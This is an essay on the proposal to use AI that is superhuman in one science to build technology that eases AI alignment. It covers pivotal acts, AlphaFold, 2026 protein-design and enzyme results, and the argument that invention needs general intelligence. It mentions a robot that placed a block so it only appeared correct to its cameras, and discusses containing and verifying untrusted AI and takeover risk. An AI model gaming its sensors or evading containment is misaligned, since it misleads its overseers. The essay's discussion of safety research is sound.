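# Using AI that is superhuman in one science to speed up solving the alignment problem

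## The proposal and how a new technology could help alignment

The alignment problem is how to build very capable AI that reliably does what its developers intend and does not act against people. Most alignment researchers study AI systems directly and look for better ways to train, inspect and restrain them. A few have suggested that developers first build an AI that beats the best human experts in one field of science or engineering but has little competence elsewhere. People would then use its designs to build a new technology that would make the alignment problem easier to solve. Candidate technologies include whole brain emulation (running a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that brain would), biological enhancement of human intelligence, molecular manufacturing (building objects by positioning molecules precisely under programmed control) and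 machine-checked mathematical proof.

The idea has no settled name. Its supporters have mostly mentioned it briefly, as one option within a larger strategy, so its parts are spread across essays, a nonprofit's fundraising page and the online supplement to a book.

### Why alignment might need outside help

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) asked what developers would have to get right before they could safely order a very capable AI to paint every car on Earth pink. They would have to convey the goal. If they hold a picture of a pink car up to a webcam, the AI receives only pixels and might learn to seek more pink pixels, or more people showing it pictures. They would also have to convey the "just" in "just paint the cars pink",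 so that the AI does not paint everything that might conceivably count as a car, or build a second AI that carries on after the first one stops. The paint must not poison anyone. An abort button must halt both the AI and any machines it has already built.

Small versions of this failure occur in ordinary robotics. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, relayed an example in a comment on Yudkowsky's page. In experiments by Chelsea Finn, a machine-learning researcher, a robot placed a block so that it appeared to the robot's cameras to be in a slot, though it was far away. Christiano thought Finn's group had fixed the problem by giving the system the positions of the robot's joints. That fix was easy because the researchers could see where the block was.

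Developers align today's models largely by having people judge the outputs, but people will not always be able to do so. The 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* states the standard worry that once a model surpasses its human supervisors, they can no longer supervise it reliably.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares also worry about the researchers themselves. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that alignment does not look unsolvable to them, but that human researchers are nowhere near a solution and are bad at telling whether they have one. They compare the field to alchemy, whose practitioners sincerely believed they were learning to turn lead into gold. Scientists normally recover from such errors because they survive their failures and learn from them. Yudkowsky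 and Soares do not expect humanity to survive a failed attempt to align a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything.

Other people who call alignment unsolved are less gloomy. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* expects ordinary machine-learning research on stronger models to solve it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats its difficulty as an unknown fact about the world. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and complains that many approaches seem to have no plan for that case except to die. The detour through a new technology is most interesting in that case, because if ordinary research is enough, there is little reason to spend years on brain scanners first.

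### The proposal as a chain

Written out, the proposal has three links:

1. A single-domain system, meaning an AI whose competence does not extend beyond one field such as protein structure or crystal design, produces designs, predictions or proofs that human experts could not have produced, or not for a long time.
2. People and laboratories test this output and turn it into a working technology.
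3. The technology speeds up alignment research, or makes the problem itself easier.

Carlsmith gives the example of a narrow "scientist AI" that helps people reach whole brain emulation. The AI might trace neurons through microscope images, for instance, while engineers build the scanners and computers. The emulated people would then do the alignment research, and no one would ask the AI what alignment requires.

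The main advantage of this indirect approach is ground truth, a reliable independent answer against which developers can score a system's output. A laboratory can test whether a protein folds as predicted, for example. According to the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, developers have no ground truth on which to train a narrow alignment-solver, and no way to check whether a plan it produced would be safe. The proposal therefore uses the AI in a field where people can check the results, and leaves alignment to people, who would be better equipped to work on it. Such a system might also need to know very little about human minds, and its developers could try to use that ignorance as a safeguard.

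Each step of the proposal can fail independently. The system may produce designs that no laboratory can build. The technology may come too late, or it may work but matter little for alignment. The most discussed objection concerns the first step. Arbital was an online encyclopaedia, and Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on alignment. Its article *Pivotal act* remarks that most interesting things require general cognitive capabilities. If inventing a powerful technology requires them too, a system able to do it would already pose the danger that the proposal was meant to avoid.

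### Four routes from a technology to alignment

A technology could supply better researchers, more time, better research tools, or outputs that people can check.

The best-known example of better researchers comes from Arbital. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that develops a device for scanning and emulating human brains. Its operators use the device to upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than life, so that a century of research takes less than four days. Yudkowsky adds that this would not save the world, because the fifty would still have to solve the alignment problem and might fail. But they would have practically unlimited time to check their work, while researchers who had not been uploaded would be racing everybody else. Biological enhancement would also produce better researchers, though Carlsmith points out that people with biological brains cannot run at computer speed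 or copy themselves. Advocates prefer enhanced humans to a smarter AI because enhanced humans would have human motives.

Technology could also buy time for researchers who are no cleverer than today's. MIRI (2017) based its whole strategy on using some "risk-mitigating technology" to end the period in which AI might cause a catastrophe at any moment. A stable period would follow in which people could work out what to do without a deadline. A milder example is monitoring and enforcement technology that helps governments hold each other to a global pause in AI development. Carlsmith lists AI labour for this purpose among his possible milestones, but notes that governments could in principle agree on a pause already, so if they lack the political will, it is unclear how much AI labour alone would add. He also notes that some versions "get very scary very fast". Equipment that can stop anyone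 from building AI can probably stop people from doing other things too.

Better research tools would let the same researchers make more progress in the same time. For example, a large advance in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, could let researchers read a model's goals from its internals instead of guessing at them from its behaviour. But the most useful tools may require a system that is expert in how AI works, which would bring the proposal closer to the more familiar plan of having AI do alignment research directly. A materials-design system that led to cheaper computer chips would avoid this problem and let researchers run more experiments, but it would also let everyone else train larger models.

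The last route relies on outputs that people can verify without trusting the system that made them. The clearest case is formal verification, which uses a machine-checked proof to show that a system meets a written specification. For example, a theorem-proving AI might prove that the software isolating an untrusted AI from the internet has no exploitable flaw. A small, simple program can check the proof line by line, so it doesn't matter whether the prover is honest. Arbital discusses an extreme version, in which an AI can only output proofs of theorems chosen in advance and a machine discards each proof after checking it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable.

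A device that proves theorems still needs somebody to write the theorem. Yudkowsky saw no obvious way to save the world by learning that particular theorems are provable, though he added that MIRI would make such a device a high priority if anyone thought of a way. Carlsmith counts a new ability to verify the safety properties of AI systems as a milestone worth considering, but he warns that focusing too much on provable safety could draw attention away from less rigorous measures that are easier to carry out.

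A single technology can serve several routes at once. Fast emulations are better researchers who also have more time.

### Pivotal acts, and a higher bar

Yudkowsky's threshold for enough help is a pivotal act. Arbital formally defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". In practice, researchers use the term for an action that changes the strategic situation so much that unaligned AI no longer threatens everyone, at least for a long time. Yudkowsky also counts actions that drastically raise the chance of reaching that situation.

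His examples show that his standard is strict. Uploading people and running them at speeds closer to an AI's would qualify. Enhancing human intelligence would qualify if the best enhanced people became significantly and qualitatively smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones. Preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising would also qualify, even if the prevention were temporary. Nanotechnology qualifies only if it gives its operators a direct way to do one of these other things.

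Yudkowsky leaves off the list curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics), and a very expensive treatment that adds the equivalent of five IQ points but works unreliably on people who are already very smart. He considers a widely used gene therapy that brought everybody up to an IQ of at least 120 a borderline case. It would transform most societies but do nothing for the smartest people, who are the ones likely to be working on alignment.

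Yudkowsky explains the difference in degree with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for catastrophic, and the dealer keeps dealing until an ace or some other game-ending card appears. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, and the fifty uploaded researchers are supposed to be such a card. A card that makes the dealer 1% slower is not pivotal, and neither is one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, although he calls the second highly desirable.

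The strictness is needed because, with a little ingenuity, one can argue that almost any project is relevant to alignment. For example, one could argue that a theorem prover helps with alignment because it advances mathematics, which is useful in alignment research. Yudkowsky replies that the prover would be one of many contributions to mathematical progress, and removing it would hardly change the outcome. The uploads, by contrast, would be the only ones in existence.

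So a pivotal act demands much more than speeding up research. A technology that let alignment researchers work twice as fast would satisfy the third link of the chain but might still fail Yudkowsky's test. Whether failing the test matters is disputed. Carlsmith objects that talk of pivotal acts tends to assume that the world is doomed by default, and that it obscures how much many people can achieve through many modest improvements. He quotes a 2022 remark by Christiano that no particular act needs to be pivotal to reduce the risk greatly. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* similarly argues that humanity could change course through many acts by many institutions, which would take more coordination than one decisive act but may be more practicable and involve less extreme risk-taking.

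Much of this disagreement comes from different estimates of how likely a good outcome already is. If the chance is around one half, ten technologies that each add a percentage point are well worth having. If the chance is close to zero because the problem is far beyond current researchers, doubling their speed leaves it close to zero, and only something on the scale of the uploads is worth planning around. A single-domain system meant for modest gains would therefore be quite different from one meant for a pivotal act, and a domain that suits the first purpose may be useless for the second.

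### Where the proposal came from

The idea grew out of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can learn and solve new problems across many unrelated fields, including ones it was not trained for. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a task-directed AGI as one that follows a series of human orders, each limited enough in scope to be completed with a bounded amount of effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, an AI that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own authority.

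Yudkowsky thought a genie would be easier to make safe because it can ask its users questions before and during a task, and it needs only as much power as the task requires. Describing one task, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, is also probably simpler than describing everything that people value. He said these advantages might take the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". He also conceded that a genie has its own drawback, since it would tempt its users for as long as they had it.

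Christiano doubted that the restriction made AI much safer. In the comments, he argued that an AI can hardly carry out instructions well unless it can predict what its user would object to, and that a system that consults a human on every important decision will be outcompeted by one that doesn't. Yudkowsky thought it was much easier to get a cautious AI to make a burrito than to get one to predict correctly what people would think about the long-run effects of AI burrito-making. He gave better than even odds that a sovereign would be a lot harder to build. A system that only gives designs to a laboratory avoids part of this disagreement, as long as the laboratory can tell a good design from a harmful one.

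A task-directed AGI has broad abilities but narrow orders, whereas a single-domain system has narrow abilities, and the published proposals moved towards the second kind only gradually. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* dates Yudkowsky's article on pivotal acts to 2015. In March 2016 Yudkowsky reported that MIRI and related organisations had become more interested in sponsoring technical work on task-directed AGI. In December 2017 MIRI described its favoured scenario, in which a careful project with a lead over its rivals builds an aligned AGI with the bare minimum of capabilities and uses it to automate a small set of science and engineering tasks, enough to end the acute danger. The term "pivotal act" spread more widely in 2020 and 2021, helped by conversations MIRI published. By January 2024 MIRI's leaders had changed their emphasis. In a strategy update that Carlsmith quotes,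 Yudkowsky and Soares held that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first pursue cognitive enhancement, for instance through uploading. Carlsmith's narrow "scientist AI" followed in March 2025. Later that year the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement included the suggestion that "carefully targeted biotech-focused AI" might help accelerate work on enhancing human intelligence.

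The AI's part in the plan shrank between 2017 and 2025. In the 2017 version, an AGI does the decisive engineering. In the 2025 supplement, a specialised system assists human biologists, and its role takes up one sentence. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether enhancement would work. Unlike the 2017 plan, the 2025 version also requires governments to stop the race to superintelligence first, because enhanced researchers would still need years or decades. Carlsmith mentions the scientist AI as one possibility among many and says he is more interested in automated alignment researchers. Nobody in this history has worked out the single-domain version in detail.

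### Cotra's similarly worded proposal

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a different research programme with a confusingly similar name, "aligning narrowly superhuman models". Her example was GPT-3, a language model of the time, which had absorbed so much medical text that it could perhaps give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. By default it did not reliably do so, because its training had taught it to continue text as a random internet user would. Cotra wanted researchers to practise getting such a model to give the advice it was capable of giving, using supervisors who knew less about medicine than the model did. In one version, non-experts would train the model without any help from experts, and researchers would then check whether the result matched what experts would have wanted.

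Cotra's programme uses "narrowly superhuman" in a weaker sense, for any model that knows more than the people supervising or using it. In the proposal to build a technology, the model has to be better than the best human experts in its field, without matching people in most others.

The two proposals favour opposite kinds of task. Cotra set aside AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, because wins and losses supply a precise training signal, which leaves little of the supervision problem to practise on. She preferred fuzzy tasks, where no simple rule can score an answer. Someone who wants a new material or a brain scanner from a single-domain system wants a precise signal, because it makes the system's output trustworthy. Cotra's programme could succeed completely without producing any new technology, because its product would be a better method of supervising AI.

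## What it takes to be superhuman in only one domain

People usually cite AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a 2020 contest for predicting the shapes of proteins, as proof that a system can be superhuman in only one domain. Few fields share the features that made protein structure a good target.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

An AI can be narrow in its training data, its outputs or its competence. Its data is narrow if developers trained it on only one field, and its outputs are narrow if it produces only one kind of thing, such as a list of atomic positions. Its competence is narrow if it can't solve problems in other fields, no matter what users connect it to. The proposal depends on narrow competence. Data and outputs are much easier to inspect, so developers may be tempted to check only those and infer that the AI's competence is narrow too.

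An AI's outputs are a poor guide to how narrow its abilities are. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a project in which Claude models designed small proteins. The laboratories that tested the designs needed only amino-acid sequences, so the output was about as narrow as AlphaFold's. But Claude is a general language model that people also use to write software and draft manuscripts. Similarly, the designers of Arbital's proof-only device restrict its output because the AI inside may be capable of much more.

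A system can also have broad data and broad outputs but narrow competence. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that large language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, although they train on text about nearly everything and can write about all of it. The biology results below make that description of current models debatable, but the idea of such a system is still coherent.

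Narrow training data is better evidence of narrow competence, though still imperfect. The developers of OpenFold, an open-source near-copy of AlphaFold, removed 95% of the broad classes of protein shape from its training set and retrained it from scratch. It still performed about as well as the first AlphaFold, a level that would have led the field a couple of years earlier. The abilities it gained beyond its training data all concerned proteins, so the experiment gives no reason to fear that a protein model will learn to write persuasively. But it does mean that developers cannot infer the limits of a system's abilities directly from its training set, and would have to test for abilities outside the field.

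### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which strongly affects what the protein can do. Reading the sequence costs a few cents, but working out the shape in a laboratory routinely takes months. AlphaFold predicts the position of each atom from the sequence and gives a confidence estimate for each part.

*How is AI impacting science?* (Nielsen 2023) outlines how DeepMind trained AlphaFold, a neural network with 93 million adjustable parameters. The training data was most of the roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein shapes that laboratories have determined since the 1970s. Training repeatedly compared the network's predictions with the measured structures and adjusted the parameters to reduce the difference.

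AlphaFold also uses evidence from evolution. It searches genetic databases for sequences similar to the protein's own, which often come from related species. If two amino acids are far apart on the chain but tend to change together across species, they probably lie close together in the folded protein, where a change in one requires a matching change in the other to preserve the shape. During training, the network also had to fill in amino acids that its developers had hidden, much as a language model fills in missing words. The databases hold hundreds of millions of sequences, far more material than the archive of structures.

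The contest, called CASP, has taken place every two years since 1994. Its organisers release the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories are still working out, so entrants cannot look up the answers. The main score, the global distance test, uses four thresholds. Let $P_d$ be the percentage of positions along the protein's backbone that a prediction places within $d$ ångströms of the measured position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Then

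$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}.$$

For example, a prediction that places 60% of positions within 1 ångström, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 85.

Through the 2010s, the CASP winner typically scored between 30 and 50. At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in the hardest category, which covers proteins with few known relatives. Leaving out the worst 5% of positions, its typical error across all categories was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. More than a hundred other groups took part, so this was a fair comparison with human experts and their software.

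AlphaFold sometimes seems to be more accurate than laboratory experiments. Nielsen cites a 2022 study by Nicholas Fowler and Mike Williamson of 904 human proteins whose structures laboratories had determined by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which infers structure from how atoms respond to a magnetic field. They concluded that AlphaFold's predictions were usually more accurate. Williamson had helped pioneer the use of NMR to determine protein structures.

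### What a domain must offer

AlphaFold's success suggests six conditions that a field should meet before developers can expect a single-domain system to become superhuman in it:

1. People can state the task as a fixed input and a fixed output. For AlphaFold, a sequence goes in and a structure comes out.
2. The input largely determines the output. Biochemists had reasons to expect that a sequence usually fixes a shape. Some sequences fold in several ways or have no stable shape, and no quantity of data would reveal a single right answer for them.
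3. Many correct examples exist, or developers can make them cheaply. Laboratories had spent five decades producing protein structures. A chess program can generate its own examples by playing against itself.
4. An objective score exists for cases that the developers have not seen. In the 1990s a Johns Hopkins group claimed to have largely solved the prediction of protein structure. Blind contests make such claims much easier to check.
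5. The task requires little knowledge from outside the field. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points out that a scientific problem needs mainly its own scientific context, and that nature does not try to deceive the investigator. Business and warfare lack this advantage, because success there depends on guessing what other people will do.
6. The answer is worth having by itself. A protein's shape saves a biologist months even if the system can do nothing further with it.

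The supply of examples is the condition that most often fails, but it may be less strict than AlphaFold's 170,000 structures suggest. OpenFold slightly outperformed the first AlphaFold when it was retrained on 1,000 randomly chosen structures, and with 10,000 it came close to the full version. However, these tests reduced only the number of structures, and a model of this kind can still learn from the much larger store of sequences.

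At the end of Nielsen's talk, Evan Miyazono asked how useful AI would be for problems without much clean data. Nielsen replied that he would have been pessimistic a year earlier, but had changed his mind because models trained on many kinds of data can apply what they learn in one field to another. He mentioned a common speculation that ChatGPT wrote better code than GitHub Copilot, a specialised programming assistant, because it was trained on so much ordinary text. He expected broad models to gradually overtake special-purpose ones, but admitted that this was "merely a story and an intuition".

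If Nielsen is right, the obvious remedy for scarce data is to train the system more broadly, which the proposal is meant to avoid. Using some data from other fields may be harmless, since AlphaFold drew on genetics and stayed narrow. But a developer who uses ordinary text to make up for a shortage of laboratory data is building a broader kind of system, and a field that needs such help is a poor candidate for the proposal.

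### The work AlphaFold left to people

King lists what people supply to a predictive model: the problem, the form of the inputs and outputs, the training data and the measure of success. The model does not determine which question matters, form a hypothesis or design an experiment to decide between two explanations. People did all of this for AlphaFold. They had identified protein folding as a problem worth solving decades before anyone could solve it.

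DeepMind released AlphaFold's predicted structures for about 215 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as experimenters had determined, without running a new experiment. But a protein's shape does not fully reveal what it does. Several biologists told Nielsen that no one would accept a prediction as true without further evidence, though a prediction is an excellent starting point and can save months of work.

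Such testimony is about individual structures. How much a whole research programme speeds up depends on how much of its time went into finding structures. If that step took a fifth of a project's time, removing it would make the project only 1.25 times as fast, because the other four fifths would remain. So even a very high contest score is a bad estimate of how much faster a technology will arrive.

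Drug development shows how much work can remain after one scientific problem is solved. A common early step is to find a molecule that binds tightly to a target protein in the body. According to Anthropic, designing this binding molecule is only the first step towards a drug-like molecule, and many of the opportunities to speed up drug development are in policy and operations, where better science would not help.

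AlphaFold also leaves people to find the explanations, because its 93 million parameters are not a theory of folding that a biologist could learn. People can sometimes learn by watching a superhuman system, though. Nielsen describes a study of the chess program AlphaZero by Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta, who found that Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, changed his openings and advanced his h-pawn much more often after DeepMind published AlphaZero's games. In 2019 Carlsen's rating rose by 37 points, while six of the other top ten players lost points. González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta could not establish how much of this was due to AlphaZero. They also found little change among the rest of the top ten, so even in chess, where anyone can replay the games, the lessons did not spread quickly.

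### The case for specialised systems

Two 2026 papers argue that AI developers should favour specialists anyway, for reasons of performance and cost. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) begins by claiming that even human intelligence is not general. People are good at the tasks that evolution prepared them for and bad at many others. Magnus Carlsen, for example, looks brilliant at chess only because other humans are so poor at it, and an ordinary computer can beat him.

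Their technical argument rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method works best on every problem. They reason that, with limited computing power, a system that concentrates on proteins should do better on them than one that also has to fold laundry. Training on several tasks at once can also cause negative transfer, in which improvement on one task harms performance on another.

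The theorem gives less support than it appears to, because it covers all conceivable problems, most of which have no learnable structure. Real problems in chemistry and biology share the same physics, so training on one may well help with the other. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that joint training can help when tasks have a common structure. They also allow that a generalist might match the specialist if it developed specialised internal parts. That exception matters a great deal for the alignment proposal, because a general model with an excellent protein module would still have broad competence.

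Belova and colleagues propose building "domain-specific superintelligence" from small language models, because giant models consume a lot of energy and, in their view, reason shallowly outside mathematics and programming. Developers would first write down a field's concepts and rules, for instance as a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts), and then generate training problems from them. If the graph records that a drug blocks an enzyme and that the enzyme activates a process, a program can generate a question that requires both facts, along with the correct answer. This could supply examples in fields that lack an archive like the one for proteins, as long as experts can write down the rules.

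Neither paper recommends keeping AI as a whole narrow. Goldfeder and colleagues want a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. That system would be generally intelligent in the usual sense. Belova and colleagues want "societies" of specialists, in which a coordinating model splits up a request and sends the parts to different experts. They expect these societies to approach the breadth of artificial general intelligence. Anyone hoping to gain safety from specialisation would have to assess the whole society, because narrow specialists could combine into a broad system.

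### General models in the laboratory

The protein-design project is the most detailed recent test of a general model in biology. Anthropic asked its models Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview to design proteins that would bind to 15 targets. The models received a long set of instructions, access to scientific papers and a large allowance of computing time, but no further scientific guidance from Anthropic's staff. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs.

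Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one success. When the models worked on all targets together over 48 hours, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs and 22.6% of Opus 4.8's succeeded. Mythos Preview reached 35.1% when it worked on each target separately. Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10% to 15%. On the target RBX1, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs from the single-target runs worked, compared with 3.7% of the designs entered in an earlier competition, and its top-ranked design outperformed the winning entry.

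Results varied by target and model. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein was confirmed to bind it. Opus 4.8 succeeded on TNFα, a difficult target for anti-inflammatory drugs, while the generally stronger Mythos Preview failed. Anthropic does not know why. Adaptyv describes the models' skill as expert-level, though it worked with Anthropic on publishing the results and sells laboratory tests of this kind.

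Claude designed the proteins by running publicly available specialist models, some of which generate protein structures and some of which predict how two proteins fit together. The result therefore doesn't show that general models beat specialised ones. Claude chose where on each target to aim, chose which tools to use and in what order, and selected the best candidates. Human experts normally spend days or weeks on this coordination. Anthropic compared Claude's hit rates with those of past projects and competition entries, but did not give human experts the same tools and computing time, so the size of Claude's contribution is uncertain.

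Specialist models also helped make up for a shortage of data. The two largest public collections of newly designed binders together contain only about 5,700 designs, of which about 770 worked, while the archive of protein structures is far larger. Tools built with one field's good data can therefore help a neighbouring field that has little, whether a person or a general model operates them.

There is much less evidence from chemistry. Anthropic gave another model, Claude Opus 5, the raw instrument files for one routine sample. Within 25 minutes, it worked out an undocumented file format and estimated the sample's purity at 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. It first reported that four peaks in the data had disappeared after a follow-up test, then checked its work and found that only two had. This result matches competent human work on one sample, but it does not show superhuman ability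 in chemistry.

Others still see a need for systems built for a particular field. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-evolving AI agents for protein discovery and directed evolution* that general agents are insufficient for complex projects, and present their own framework for protein research. Anthropic itself has described how easily a general agent makes mistakes in biological databases designed for people, such as treating a partial genome as complete. Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, uses some agents to search the literature and another to analyse laboratory data, according to Clinical Laboratory International's report on a May 2026 paper in *Nature*. Unlike AlphaFold, Robin can use the results to propose follow-up experiments.

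Jonah Cool of Anthropic drew the same contrast in Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). He called AlphaFold's achievement "incredible" but said Anthropic wanted AI that works with teams throughout the scientific process. Judging by these cases, specialized models still lead on well-defined predictions, while general models are taking over the work between predictions.

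### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic made a stronger claim in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, which announced that Claude agents had found the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The comparison with CRISPR attracted a lot of attention because scientists had turned CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, into a gene-editing tool.

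The agents were looking for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* describes a survey of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 relevant genes and picked out 20 candidates. One agent noticed an unusual array of repeated DNA beside one of these genes in certain viruses that infect bacteria. Each repeat was about 200 letters long. Standard software sorts sequences by features that people choose in advance, so it can miss an unusual array like this.

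Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He had shared unpublished drafts about them with Claude and worried that Anthropic had used the drafts in training. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Irish Times, says that Anthropic denied this, stating that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. The New York Times reviewed messages and files that seemed to show that Claude was extensively involved in Mestre's research. Mestre conceded that he could not be sure Anthropic had relied on his work, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that it did.

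Mestre has a good claim to have known about the system first, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times that many people in the field knew of it. Claude may still have found it independently. If Anthropic's denial is correct, Claude took less than a day to reach an observation that specialists had made but not published, which would be a strong result for a general model. If Mestre's drafts did influence the model, the episode is poor evidence that it can make discoveries unaided.

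The finding is also modest so far. Nobody has established what the system does, human scientists did all the experiments, and the work has not passed peer review. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told Scripps News that the results were very interesting but preliminary, and did not demonstrate gene editing (*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

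A specialised model contributed to a similar discovery in a very different way, by sorting proteins for a search that people ran. The McGovern Institute describes how Feng Zhang's laboratory found TIGR-Tas, another system with regularly repeated sequences. Its proteins were too diverse for standard methods of comparison, so the researchers used a protein language model to sort them into families, and one family stood out.

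### Interesting, superhuman and general

Alignment researchers have an informal rule that any performance by current AI has at most two of three properties: being interesting (its outputs are new and useful), being superhuman (it outperforms people), and being general (it reflects understanding that applies across fields). AlphaFold's predictions are interesting and superhuman but not general. A language model that instantly writes a poem using only words that begin with "m" is superhuman and, in a weak sense, general, but the poem is not very interesting. A method for training neural networks applies to many fields and yields interesting models, but it is still a worse learner than a person.

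The binder project is the most plausible counterexample from 2026 biology. Its outputs were new and potentially useful, some of them beat the best published designs, and Claude, a general model, directed the work. Coordinating the specialist tools was itself expert work, and Claude apparently did it faster than experts do. This weakens the reply that the superhuman part came from the tools and the generality from Claude. The enzyme discovery is a weaker counterexample because its novelty is in dispute. Recent AI results in mathematics are stronger evidence against the rule, which no longer looks like a reliable description of what AI can do.

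The proposal can work without the rule. It needs systems that are interesting and superhuman without being general, and AlphaFold is still one. But developers now have a general alternative that saves them work, so they need a reason not to use it.

In protein design, we can estimate how much slower the work would be without a general model to run the specialist tools. People can run the tools themselves, but Anthropic says this often takes weeks. Laboratory testing also takes weeks, whoever produced the designs. If each stage takes three weeks, a cycle of design and testing takes six weeks when people run the tools and a little over three when Claude does. A project that refused to use the general model on safety grounds would therefore take nearly twice as long per cycle.

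## The argument that inventing technology requires general intelligence

A project that does without general models accepts slower work in return for safety. The main objection to the proposal, that no such trade is possible, has four premises:

1. Developing a useful new technology means solving many unlike problems, some of which nobody can foresee.
2. A single system that solves all of them needs general reasoning.
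3. Developers cannot confine general reasoning to the field they intended it for.
4. A system with general reasoning is dangerous unless its developers have aligned it.

If all four are true, developers would have to solve the alignment problem before they could safely run the system meant to help them solve it.

Much of the argument comes from online conversations in September 2021 between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. Ngo expected AI to become extremely good at research before it became extremely good at seizing power. Yudkowsky thought the two abilities were much closer than they look. Rob Bensinger of MIRI and the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis each published a version of the argument in 2023.

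### Many unlike problems

Ngo suggested that a scientific AI might need only a little ability to reason about its effects on the world, much less than a chief executive needs. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the underlying abilities. In the sixteenth century, for example, making one dose of an mRNA vaccine would have been almost as hard as making a hundred million. One dose requires knowledge of viruses and genes, a way to make RNA, a way to get it into cells, and instruments to check each step. Anyone who had all that could make the other doses comparatively easily.

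Scientific work also differs in kind from proving theorems. Yudkowsky noted that a scientist has to come up with hypotheses about the real world, which a theorem-proving program need not do. Often the scientist must also devise an experiment for which rival hypotheses predict different results. And people have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a machine can check a proof.

Developers cannot get round this variety by training a system on the whole job. In MIRI's *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky argues that letting a system learn from a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would be too expensive. The system would have to learn on cheaper problems and apply its ability to very different ones.

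This argument is convincing for a technology that people must invent from nothing, but weaker for an improvement to an existing one. People solved most of the different kinds of problems involved in an existing technology long ago, and companies sell the solutions. For example, people developing a better battery don't have to discover electricity. Some surprises will remain, but people who have built batteries before are well placed to deal with them.

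### What general reasoning is supposed to be

In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger calls the relevant kind of AI "STEM-level AGI", which he defines as AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people do. Such a system might not know any physics, as many clever people don't, but it could learn it.

The human brain is the best evidence that such machinery can exist. As Bensinger points out in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), humans do astrophysics even though evolution never selected our ancestors for it. Arbital's article *General intelligence* describes bees and beavers, which build hives and dams by instinct, and a human who looks at both and imagines a gigantic dam with a honeycomb inside it. Deep Blue, the chess program that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses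 as a prime example of narrow AI, is more like the bee. A system that had to solve every problem in a field would need to be more like the human, because its designers couldn't build in instincts for problems they hadn't foreseen.

Bensinger suspects that someone could in principle build a system that did all the work of one hard science without the machinery for the others, but he very strongly expects developers to find general reasoners first, as evolution did. So his version of the premise is a forecast about which kind of system is easier to invent. The protein-design work of 2026 fits this forecast, since Anthropic used a general model to choose among the specialist tools and run them.

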